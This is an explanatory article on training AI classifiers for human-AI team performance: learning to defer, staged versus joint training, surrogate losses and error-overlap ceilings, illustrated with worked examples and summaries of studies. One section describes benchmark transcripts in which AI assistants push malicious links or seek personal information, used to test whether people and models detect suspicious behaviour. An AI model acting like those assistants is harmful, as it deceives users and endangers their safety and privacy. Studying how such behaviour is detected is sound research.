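# How much human-AI teams gain when the AI is trained for team performance

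## What does it mean to train an AI for the team?

In a human-AI team, a person and a machine-learning model share a stream of decisions, such as reading medical scans or screening online posts for hate speech. Engineers usually train the model as if it would work alone, aiming to maximize its standalone accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right when it decides all of them. The alternative is to train it on a team-utility objective, which scores the final decisions of human and AI together and subtracts a penalty for the human's effort. The two goals can favor different models, because a model's weakness on some kind of case doesn't hurt the team if those cases always go to a person who handles them well.

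There are two common ways to divide the work. In a deferral system, the software chooses which cases to answer itself and hands the rest to a human, whose answer is final. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out easily detected posts and human moderators screen the others. In an advice system, the human decides every case after seeing the model's recommendation, which they can accept or override. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes deferral as allocating authority and advice as allocating information. Some advice systems borrow from deferral by withholding the recommendation when the human is more likely to be right.

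The choice between advice and deferral affects how researchers can measure team performance. The result of an advice system depends on how well people judge when to trust the machine. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, prefer deferral partly because people given a machine's second opinion tend to over-rely on it when it is wrong. Researchers can compute the result of a deferral system from stored records of the true answer, the model's answer, the human's answer and who decided. Those working on learning to defer, the field that trains such systems, have mostly done so.

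### A deferral system with 1,000 scans

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans, one radiologist and a deferral system. The system has a classifier, which predicts "disease" or "no disease", and a router, which decides whether the classifier or the radiologist answers for each scan. Many papers call the router the "rejector". If the router sends 250 scans to the radiologist, the classifier decides the other 750, and the system's coverage is 75%.

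Suppose the classifier gets 33 of its 750 scans wrong and the radiologist gets 27 of the other 250 wrong, so the team makes 60 errors. A team-utility objective must also weigh the radiologist's time against those errors. If one reading counts as one twenty-fifth of an error, the 250 readings add the equivalent of 10 errors, and the total is 70, or 0.07 per scan.

The general formula for that total is the team loss:

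L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c) ]

Here x is the case, y the true answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the human's. The router's output r(x) is 1 when it defers to the human and 0 when it does not. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, c is the cost of asking the human, and E means the average over cases. The formula adds the classifier's error on the cases it keeps, the human's error on the deferred cases, and the cost of asking for each deferral. In practice, some errors can count more than others; a missed cancer, for example, might count double.

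The best possible router defers a case when the human's chance of error plus c is smaller than the classifier's chance of error. But nobody knows either chance exactly, and the router must estimate both from x alone, even though the radiologist may have seen the patient's file.

Many experiments set c to zero and report only accuracy. Coverage then matters, because a system can raise its accuracy by asking the human more often. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image experiments, their jointly trained system was right on 96.29% of cases and a simpler rival on 95.09%. Coverage was about 52% for the jointly trained system and 79% for the rival, so the more accurate system asked the human more than twice as often. At those two settings, the rival does better overall once the penalty for asking the human exceeds about 4% of the penalty for an error.

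The formula grew out of rejection learning, an older method in which a model may decline a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss of the actual decision-maker downstream and called the result learning to defer. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the human is equally good on every example. For example, a model that is unsure about non-pigmented melanoma would pass those cases on under rejection learning, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied the idea to photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm 4%, and the best division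 of the images between them lowered it to roughly 3.5%. Part of that gain came from using the freed effort to have several doctors look at each remaining image.

### Joint training and staged training

Raghu and colleagues left their classifier unchanged and worked only on the routing. This is staged training, which Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, define in two steps. The first step finds the classifier with the lowest average error, ignoring the human. The second holds that classifier fixed and finds the router that minimises the team loss. Joint training searches for the classifier and router together, so the classifier changes to suit the human. Other papers, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), call the two approaches "two-stage" and "single-stage".

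Staged training is already partly training for the team, since its second step uses the team loss. It also lets the classifier learn from every case with a known answer, including the many that no radiologist in the study has read, whereas plain joint training needs the human's answer on each training case. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) links the growth of staged methods to large pretrained models. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), for example, the classifier and expert are both frozen, and the only part trained is a small network that uses the classifier's output probabilities to score each case for deferral.

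Joint training can't minimise the team loss directly with gradient-based methods. This loss counts errors, so it jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong and is flat everywhere else, which gives training no direction. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more class. For a task with K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores and chooses the option with the highest. On training cases that the human got wrong, the ordinary loss pushes the network towards the true answer. On cases that the human got right, the loss rewards both the true answer and "defer", since either is acceptable.

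A weight α controls how far the classifier specialises by multiplying the reward for the true answer on cases the human got right. At α = 1 the classifier is still trained to get every case right, while at α = 0 it gets no reward for correctly answering cases the human got right.

Training both parts in a single run does not guarantee such specialisation. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that keeps the classifier's part separate from the part that estimates each expert's accuracy. If the two parts use separate networks, they can be trained with this loss in one stage or two, and either way the classifier learns what it would have learned without the human. A paper's description of its training as "joint" is therefore weak evidence that the classifier adapted to a human.

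### Where a gain comes from

Suppose that on the 1,000 scans, the radiologist alone would make 120 errors and the classifier alone 100. To show that teamwork helps, we have to compare the team with the better of the two, here the classifier. A team that makes fewer errors than either would alone has achieved complementarity.

The simplest improvement is a confidence threshold, also called selective prediction, which defers to the radiologist whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a set level. This rule uses no information about the radiologist, so it will defer scans that the radiologist finds even harder than the classifier does. A confidence comparison adds a second model that predicts how likely the radiologist is to be right on each scan, and the system defers when that prediction exceeds the classifier's own confidence. Both rules leave the classifier unchanged, unlike the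 last step, joint training.

| Arrangement | Scans read by the radiologist | Team errors | Errors plus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 1,000 | 120 | 160 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Confidence threshold | 300 | 70 | 82 |
| Confidence comparison | 250 | 60 | 70 |
| Joint training | 250 | 58 | 68 |

A paper about the system in the last row could truthfully report that it cut errors by 42% compared with AI alone. But 40 of the 42 avoided errors could have been avoided without changing the classifier, and joint training prevented the other two. The classifier may still have changed a good deal. For example, it might now make 31 errors on the 750 scans it keeps, down from 33, and 79 on the 250 it hands over, up from 67. Its standalone accuracy would then have dropped from 90% to 89% while the team improved.

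Published results can show the same pattern. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on 24,783 tweets, sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, with a programmed expert that made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English. The classifier alone was right on 89.5% of tweets, the confidence comparison on 92.42% and joint training on 92.91%. Joint training therefore accounts for about half a percentage point of the 3.4-point gain over AI alone. A router given the expert's error rates in advance reached only 93.22%, so any method had little room to improve further. In Raghu and colleagues' retina study, none of the gain came from joint training, because the classifier never changed.

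The strength of confidence rules varies from task to task, so these cases do not establish how strong they are in general. They do show that a claim for joint training needs to be tested against a well-tuned confidence comparison, with the same human, the same kind of classifier and the same penalty for consulting the human. Even then, for any given classifier, no router can correct the scans that the radiologist and classifier both get wrong, and this overlap limits performance in every row of the table that combines the two.

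### Three kinds of evidence

The human in these experiments is often a program. A simulated expert follows a rule that the researchers wrote. Mozannar and Sontag's expert for a ten-class image task, for example, is perfect on the first k classes and guesses on the others. Madras and colleagues trained a second model on information hidden from the first and used it as the decision-maker. In one scenario they also flipped 30% of its answers for one group of people, to imitate inconsistency. Simulation is useful for studying methods because the researchers know where the expert is strong, can check whether the router learned this, and can vary that strength. But the size of the gain depends on the rule they chose. An expert whose skill switches from perfect to random at a class boundary is much easier for a router to learn than most radiologists would be.

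Recorded labels are answers that real people gave earlier, outside the system under test. Experimenters replay them whenever the router defers. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) used galaxy classifications by single volunteers and diagnoses by pathologists who had examined lymph-node slides under realistic time pressure. Such data can show whether human errors follow a pattern that a router can learn, which simulation assumes. How accurate the people appear depends on where the "true" answer comes from. For the pathology slides, it was a separate expert diagnosis made without a time limit. In two of the datasets that Mozannar and colleagues assembled in 2023, it is the consensus of several annotators, and the "human" is one of them drawn at random. That person helped define the answer they are marked against, so they will probably look more accurate than an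 outsider would.

Replayed answers also cannot change in response to the system. The pathologists in the archive did not know that a machine had picked out certain slides as too hard for it, and they did not spend a day reading only those slides. A live user study, in which people decide cases while working with the system, is the only one of the three that can measure how they respond. It is nearly indispensable for advice systems, because an answer someone gave without seeing a recommendation does not show what they would have done with one. But every decision takes a person's time, so live studies usually compare fewer systems on fewer cases, and a difference as small as the half point on the tweets would be hard to detect.

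## How much can a team gain at most?

A team's highest possible accuracy is 1 minus the error overlap, which is the share of cases that the classifier and the human both get wrong. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either of them gives it, so it would fail only on those cases.

Let a be the AI's error rate and o the error overlap. The AI alone is right on 1 − a of the cases, so the most that routing can add is

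ceiling on the gain = (1 − o) − (1 − a) = a − o

The most a team can gain over the AI alone is the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the human is right. This share can't exceed the AI's error rate, a, so even a very good human can add little to a very accurate AI.

Real routers also make the opposite mistake, handing over cases that the AI had right and the human gets wrong. What the team actually gains over the AI alone is

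realised gain = P(deferred, only the human right) − P(deferred, only the AI right)

If the human and the AI would both get a case right, or both get it wrong, deferring it to the human takes up the human's time without changing accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases where only the human is right the "opportunity" and the share where only the AI is right the "risk".

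Suppose the AI makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases and the human makes 150. The table shows what happens if they share 15 of those errors and if they share 80.

| | 15 shared errors | 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 830 |
| Only the human right | 85 | 20 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 80 |
| Accuracy with perfect routing | 98.5% | 92.0% |
| Ceiling on the gain over the AI | 8.5 points | 2.0 points |

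Chance alone would produce 15 shared errors, since the human would get 15% of the AI's 100 errors wrong. Eighty shared errors correspond to a correlation of about 0.6 between the AI's errors and the human's. The AI scores 90% and the human 85% in both columns, so we can't tell from standalone accuracy which column a team is in.

With 15 shared errors, a router that hands over 60 of the 85 useful cases and 15 of the 135 harmful ones gains 45 cases, which brings the team to 94.5%. In the other column, a router of the same skill would hand over about 14 of the 20 useful cases and about 8 of the 70 harmful ones, a gain of 6 cases. Handing over every case loses 50 cases in either column.

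The ceiling is higher than a real team can reach, because it counts lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will be right on about half of the AI's errors, and a perfect router would send that person all of those cases. A real router can't, because nothing in a case shows whether the guess will be right.

The ceiling also applies only to systems that choose between two finished answers. Suppose a person labels a photograph "dog" and the model gives "cat" 45% and "bear" 40%. If people often mistake bears for dogs, the best combined answer may be "bear", which was neither one's top answer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) combined labels and probabilities this way in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. On one set of small photographs, the person was wrong on 4.62%, the model on 6.10% and the combination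 on 2.85%. But this method needs a human label for every image, so it saves the person no effort.

### How retraining can move the ceiling

Joint training, unlike a router, can change how many errors the human and the AI share. In the column with 80 shared errors, suppose retraining fixes 50 of these but adds 60 new errors on cases the human gets right. The AI now makes 110 errors instead of 100, but only 30 are shared, so the ceiling on team accuracy rises from 92% to 97%. Such tradeoffs matter most for a model with too little capacity to get everything right.

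To make this trade, the classifier has to recognise the cases that the human finds hard. Suppose instead that the human makes errors at random, on 15% of cases of every kind. The human will then be wrong on 15% of the cases the AI gets wrong, so the overlap is 0.15 × a and the ceiling on team accuracy is 1 − 0.15a. The only way to raise this ceiling is to lower a, the AI's error rate, which ordinary accuracy training already does.

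The same holds if the human's errors follow a pattern that depends on something not included in the features x. A radiologist may make more mistakes at the end of a shift, for example, but the scan doesn't show the time. Joint training can help more when the errors are concentrated in recognisable cases, as the pathologists' errors were in the data that Wilder and colleagues used.

### Formal conditions for complementarity

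Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a human and a machine make a better pair than two humans or two machines. This is a stricter standard than beating each party alone. In their model, each party gives every possible label a noisy score, and ρ is the correlation between the two parties' scores. For two equally able parties, the accuracy of the pair rises with

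r = (s/σ) · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where s is how far the correct label's score stands out on average and σ is the size of the noise. At ρ = 1 the second party adds nothing, because the square root equals 1. At ρ = 0 it equals 1.41.

The estimates of ρ come from 145 people and five image classifiers, which all sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes. ρ was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, and about 0.7 between two humans or two machines. With these values, the formula gives a factor of 1.20 for a human-machine pair and 1.08 for a pair of humans.

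Steyvers and colleagues found that human and machine needed similar accuracy as well as low correlation. The difference in accuracy had to fall within a fairly narrow band, which would have limits even if ρ were zero. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports similar conditions for a scheme in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. The scheme is a promising replacement for a majority vote of three people if the AI is at least about as accurate as one person and its decisions correlate less with people's decisions than those correlate with each other. Steyvers and colleagues suggest changing the AI's training objective to lower the correlation.

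Calibrated confidence scores do not guarantee a gain, even when one is possible. An agent's scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out positive. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied yes-or-no decisions by agents whose probabilities are calibrated. They call a fixed rule for combining the probabilities "reliable" if it never does worse than the least accurate agent. They proved that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain.

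A sensible rule, such as following whoever is more confident, can make a team less accurate than either member alone. Suppose an AI is 80% confident on each of 100 scans and gets 80 right. A radiologist is 90% confident on 50 of the scans and gets 45 of them right, and is 70% confident on the other 50 and gets 35 right. Both are calibrated, and both get 80 right in total. If the AI is right on all 50 scans in the first group and 30 in the second, the rule takes the radiologist's 45 correct answers and the AI's 30, for a total of 75. Following whoever is less confident would give 85.

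This pattern shows up only in records of how both parties did on the same scans, not in either party's confidence. Researchers use such records in learning to defer. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either such joint data or independent errors, and nobody can generally ensure that a human and an AI err independently. The exception for certainty suggests a more modest arrangement, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

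People in advice systems often don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone in that position can be sure of benefiting. For numerical predictions, the condition is

γ < δ · v

Here γ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance they will assume between the AI's prediction and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in their predictions that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any useful AI is good enough. The more positively correlated the errors are, the better the AI or the worse the human has to be.

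Byun and Wilder then measured these correlations for GPT-5 models. The correlation with human errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of 43 social-science experiments. The forecasting correlation is probably high partly because events that no one could have foreseen push every forecaster's error in the same direction. They also tried prompts meant to make the model think differently from people, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, the model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast still fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490. Recalibrated human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524. They concluded that getting a model to make the right kind of errors may require changes in training.

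People can also misjudge how much their information overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses the case where a person treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both rely on the same information. That person counts the shared evidence twice, and the loss grows with the overlap.

### GPT-5-mini and 420 people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured both the largest gain a team could make and the gain teams actually made. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, web searches and logic puzzles. Three of the sources were sets of transcripts, and raters had to judge whether the AI assistant in each transcript was behaving suspiciously. For the main comparison, 420 paid online workers answered without help from the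 study's AI, though they could search the web. At least three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used as the human answer. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer was used as the AI answer.

The model got 98.3% right on one set of factual questions, which left almost no room for improvement, so Xu and colleagues dropped that set from the routing tests. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune the routers and the other 952 to test them. The humans answered 49.9% of the test questions correctly, GPT-5-mini 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%.

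The humans were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 77.8% accuracy. The combination gained 0.4 points, less than 5% of the possible 8.9. This was a gain of 4 questions out of a possible 85 or so, three of them web-search questions and one a science question. The combination's 69.3% accuracy was also the best result among several routing rules on the test questions. Xu and colleagues estimated afterwards that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

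All the routing rules relied on confidence, and the best sent between 93% and 99% of questions to the AI. Confidence is useful for routing only if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. The best reached 0.81 on a sample from all the tasks, but on the 306 suspicious-behavior transcripts every method scored about 0.5. In one set of those transcripts, the model was wrong about 40% of the time and still highly confident. Recalibrating the scores couldn't help, because they didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

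Even where low confidence did identify the model's errors, the humans often made the same ones. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right and the human majority got 35.2%, so low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for both. Over the whole test set, the figures imply that both were wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with about 16% if their errors had been independent. The AI alone was right about three times as often as the humans alone, so routing questions carelessly between them would lose more correct answers than it gained.

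Xu and colleagues also tried to make people better at the questions on which the model was least confident. When they showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, average individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. But accuracy rose 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Helping people with questions that the AI already gets right doesn't raise the most a team can gain over the AI.

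A second method had the model split each question into subtasks and pass the uncertain ones to a person. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but the final answer was wrong on every suspicious-behavior transcript in the low-confidence test set. The model had based its subtasks on the topic of the conversation. For example, it turned a chat in which a tutor pushed a malicious link into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was suspicious. On the full test set, neither method beat the 69.3% that the team reached without assistance.

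The disagreements between the humans and the AI followed some patterns. The 12 web-search questions that only the humans got right all needed a single lookup, while those that only the AI got right needed a chain of facts. In one set of transcripts, people caught assistants that were trying to get personal information, and the AI caught suspicious links and code. A router that uses the content of the question might therefore do better than one that uses only confidence.

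### Error overlap with newer models

Later in 2026, several members of the same group tested that idea in a study by Shi and colleagues. The study used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, 416 human raters and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Raters were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and where Gemini was wrong on 13.2%. The table compares the two studies on their test questions, and all of its human results come from people working without AI help.

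| Study and model | Humans alone | AI alone | Perfect routing | Best router tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | about 77.8% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 79.1% | 68.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 64.6% | 64.9% | 78.1% | 65.7% |

Shi and colleagues admitted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several because AI had nearly solved them, so the higher ceilings do not show that newer models leave more room for humans. Their results do suggest that a human is a better partner for an AI than another AI is. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall.

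People and models also struggle with different things on other 2026 benchmarks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares people with 18 models on questions meant to be easy for humans. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. A router can detect differences like these from the question alone.

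In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, so difficulty was partly shared between people and models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. Those puzzles raise the maximum a team can gain over the human alone, but not over the AI alone.

Routing in Shi and colleagues' study again achieved little of the possible gain. With Sonnet, the best router gained 0.9 points out of a possible 12.1, or about 7%. With Gemini, the humans were right and the AI wrong on 418 questions. A rule that compared the humans' confidence with Gemini's corrected 86 of these, but its net gain was only about 28 questions, so it also replaced almost 60 correct AI answers with wrong human ones. A rule that used only Gemini's confidence corrected 15.

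The router that read the questions did no better. Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns from the earlier study into instructions for a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which then chose between human and AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, it scored about one point below AI alone and 15 points below perfect routing. The patterns didn't carry over well to new tasks. Routing by confidence can also fail, because a model can be consistently wrong. On unsafe tasks for a household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 questions that the humans answered correctly, so the confidence comparison kept Sonnet's answer.

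Showing people the AI's suggestions reduced the team's maximum possible gain. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. That cuts the share of questions where only the human is right from 12.7% to about 7%. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

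They also trained a router on records of whether the humans or the AI had been right, which is a form of staged training. The frozen AI was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The router sent 95.8% of questions to the humans, who were more accurate than Qwen overall. On the rest, it gained 36 questions that only the AI got right and lost 23 that only the humans got right. It therefore got 13 more questions right than always asking the humans would have, while perfect routing would have added about 330.

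## When should team training beat accuracy training?

In that last test, only the router could adapt to the humans. Joint training would have let the Qwen model adapt too. How much this can help depends on how good the classifier already is. If it has enough capacity and data to find the best answer to every case, joint and staged training produce the same system. Joint training can therefore do better only when the model's capacity or the data is limited.

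### The ideal classifier is the same for every router

Mozannar and Sontag show this by looking at one case at a time. Take any fixed router. On a case x that the router keeps, the classifier contributes this much to the team loss:

P(h(x) ≠ y | x) = 1 − P(y = h(x) | x)

When the router leaves a case to the classifier, the expected loss is smallest if the classifier's answer, h(x), is the most probable label. When the router defers a case, the classifier's answer doesn't affect the loss, so the most probable label is as good as any other. A classifier that always gives the most probable label is therefore the best choice whatever the router does, and it also has the highest standalone accuracy.

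For example, suppose 70% of scans with a certain appearance show disease, and the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. A classifier that answers "disease" will be wrong on 30% of these scans, and one that answers "no disease" will be wrong on 70%. The radiologist is wrong on only 20%, so the router should defer the scans to the radiologist if a reading costs less than a tenth as much as an error. But "disease" is still the classifier's better answer, however skilled the radiologist is.

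In this ideal setting, the first step of staged training finds the best classifier and the second adds the best router, so joint training can't do better. This holds even if the human knows things that x doesn't include, because that knowledge affects which cases to defer but not which label is most probable given x. If some errors are worse than others, the best answer is the label with the lowest expected loss, and engineers can train for that without any data about the human. The argument doesn't apply to advice systems, where the classifier's answer can change what the human decides.

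### One straight line and two groups

Real classifiers often fall short of this ideal. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate two answers with a straight line. The human is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line separates the answers. In the smaller group, a line separates them well. Accuracy training minimizes errors over both groups, so the resulting line is likely to fit neither. The team would do best with a line fitted to the smaller group alone.

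A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The classifier sees two measurements for each of 1,000 cases, which form four tight clusters at the corners of a square. Group A, on the left, has 300 "no" cases at the top and 300 "yes" cases at the bottom. Group B, on the right, has 200 "yes" cases at the top and 200 "no" cases at the bottom. The human is always right on group A and guesses on group B. A single straight line can classify any three clusters correctly, but not all four.

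| | Line trained for accuracy | Line trained for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors in group A | 0 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
| Classifier's errors in group B | 200 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Standalone accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Cases sent to the human | 200 | 300 |
| Team errors | 100 | 0 |

A classifier trained for accuracy misclassifies one of the two smaller corners, both in group B. The best router sends those 200 cases to the human, who guesses and gets about 100 of them wrong. A jointly trained classifier misclassifies a corner of group A, where the human gets every case right. This lowers the classifier's own accuracy by ten points but raises the team's by ten. If the classifier could draw two lines, it would get all 1,000 cases right by itself, and joint training would have no advantage.

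Mozannar and Sontag also tested the idea on 200 randomly generated datasets, using linear models and a programmed expert that was strong on one group. Their joint method beat the confidence comparison by an average of 6.4 points, but only when the weight α was 0, which removes the reward for answering correctly where the human is right. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched the confidence comparison, because the classifier was still trained to fit both groups.

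In the original example, the larger group has two parts that are hard for different reasons. One part needs a complicated curve, which a bigger model could learn from enough examples. In the other, the human relies on information that isn't in the input x, so no model can learn the answers, however much data it has. For that part, the team depends on the router to identify which cases to hand to the human.

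### Bounds on the advantage

Charusaie and colleagues worked out how the largest possible advantage of joint training depends on the complexity of the classifier. They measured complexity by VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which a type of model can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a straight line on two measurements, it is 3. They then supposed that both kinds of training find their optimum with unlimited data, and looked for the data and the human that make the gap in team error as wide as possible. If d_H is the VC dimension of the classifier and d_R that of the router, this worst-case gap Δ satisfies

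1 / (d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R / d_H

The lower bound comes from a construction much like the four corners. It uses d_H + 1 kinds of case, almost equally common, and the classifier can't get all of them right at once. The human is right on the most common kind and wrong on the rarest. Accuracy training produces a classifier that is wrong on the rarest kind, because that adds the fewest errors, but the human is wrong on those cases too. Joint training produces a classifier that is wrong on the most common kind and leaves those cases to the human, so the team makes no errors. The gap is the share of the rarest kind, which is just under 25% for a straight line on two measurements and just under 1% for a classifier with a VC dimension of 99.

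The upper bound applies to the most favorable types of classifier and router with the given VC dimensions, so other types with the same dimensions could have a larger gap. It also rules nothing out when the router is as complex as the classifier, since the ratio is then 1. For a network with a VC dimension in the millions, the gap guaranteed by the lower bound is less than one case in a million, even on the least favorable data. The theorem therefore leaves open whether large networks would gain usefully from team training.

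Charusaie and colleagues also looked for the trend in practice, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a programmed expert that was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the router's complexity fixed. They point out that a small gap means only that engineers may be able to train the classifier without knowing how the human performs, not that the human is unnecessary.

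### When few cases have a human answer

Limited data can favor either approach. Mozannar and Sontag's joint method had a larger advantage over the confidence comparison when training images were scarce, which they attribute to training one network instead of two. But they had the expert's answer for every training image.

Suppose instead that a hospital has 100,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses and its radiologist has read 2,000 of them. Staged training can fit the classifier to all 100,000, while plain joint training can use only the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues derived an upper bound on the team error of each approach. The part of the bound that reflects the difficulty of learning the classifier typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so here it would be about seven times smaller for staged training. They assume that the model can represent the ideal classifier,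 in which case joint training has no long-run advantage to make up for using less data.

Comparing upper bounds can't prove that staged training wins, but in an experiment on the same photographs, it did better when the expert had labelled only a small share of the images. Joint training improved when the network was first trained on all the known answers, but it still did worse than staged training when expert labels were scarce.

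Two methods make better use of a small number of human answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict whether the human would be wrong on an image, then used its predictions to fill in the missing records. Charusaie and colleagues suggest asking the human about cases where candidate models of the human's errors disagree. Under strong assumptions, including that some model can predict the human's errors perfectly, cutting the team's error from 10% to 1% this way takes roughly twice as many human answers. If the cases are chosen at random, their bound on the number of answers grows more than a hundredfold.

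### What different surrogate losses reward

Even where a better team exists, the surrogate loss may not lead to it. The main difference between losses is how they treat the classifier on cases that the human gets right. Let p_true be the probability that the network gives to the true answer, and p_defer the probability it gives to "defer". For these cases, Mozannar and Sontag's loss at α = 1 is

−log p_true − log p_defer

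In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a "realizable" loss that adds the two probabilities before taking the logarithm:

−2 log(p_true + p_defer)

The table gives both losses for three possible outputs on such a case.

| True answer | Defer | Wrong answers | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Realizable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 4.63 | 0.02 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 4.63 | 0.02 |

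For cases the human gets right, Mozannar and Sontag's loss is lowest when the system splits its probability evenly between the true answer and deferring. It therefore penalises the classifier for missing the true answer even when the system is almost certain to defer. In the four-corner example, this pulls the line back towards corners that the human already handles. Setting α to 0 removes the pull, but the loss is then lowest when the system defers every case the human gets right, including those the classifier could have answered. The realizable loss is almost zero whether the system answers correctly or defers to a human who is right, so the classifier can specialise.

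The two losses also came with different guarantees. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is consistent, which means that minimising it over all possible functions gives the best classifier and router. But joint training has no advantage over staged training when models are that flexible. Mozannar and colleagues proved a guarantee that is more useful for limited models. If some classifier and router of the chosen type make no team errors, as in the four-corner example, then minimising the realizable loss finds such a pair. The proof requires a mild condition that linear models and common neural networks meet. They couldn't determine whether their loss was also consistent in Mozannar and Sontag's sense, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*.

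Both guarantees depend on training reaching the minimum, which can be hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when two straight lines, one for the classifier and one for the router, would make no team errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that beats a coin toss by a fixed margin. (The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.) Training with their realizable loss has no worst-case guarantee of speed, because gradient descent can get stuck before the minimum. In their simulated tests with a perfect pair available, it reached zero training error. On 1,000 noisier simulated cases, where the lowest possible team error was 7.5%, team error was 17.8% with the realizable loss, 21.4% with the best earlier method, and 11.2% with an exact but much slower search.

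### How joint training can weaken the classifier

A loss that lets the classifier ignore the cases it defers to the human also throws away training signal, because a complex model can learn useful features from those cases. Mozannar and colleagues warn that their classifier may have a high error rate on deferred cases, which could be a large part of the data. This doesn't hurt the team while the human is there to answer them, but the classifier would be a poor substitute if the human were unavailable. They therefore mix in some of the ordinary accuracy loss and tune its weight on separate data. The mixed loss no longer has the realizable guarantee, so they also tune the threshold for deferring.

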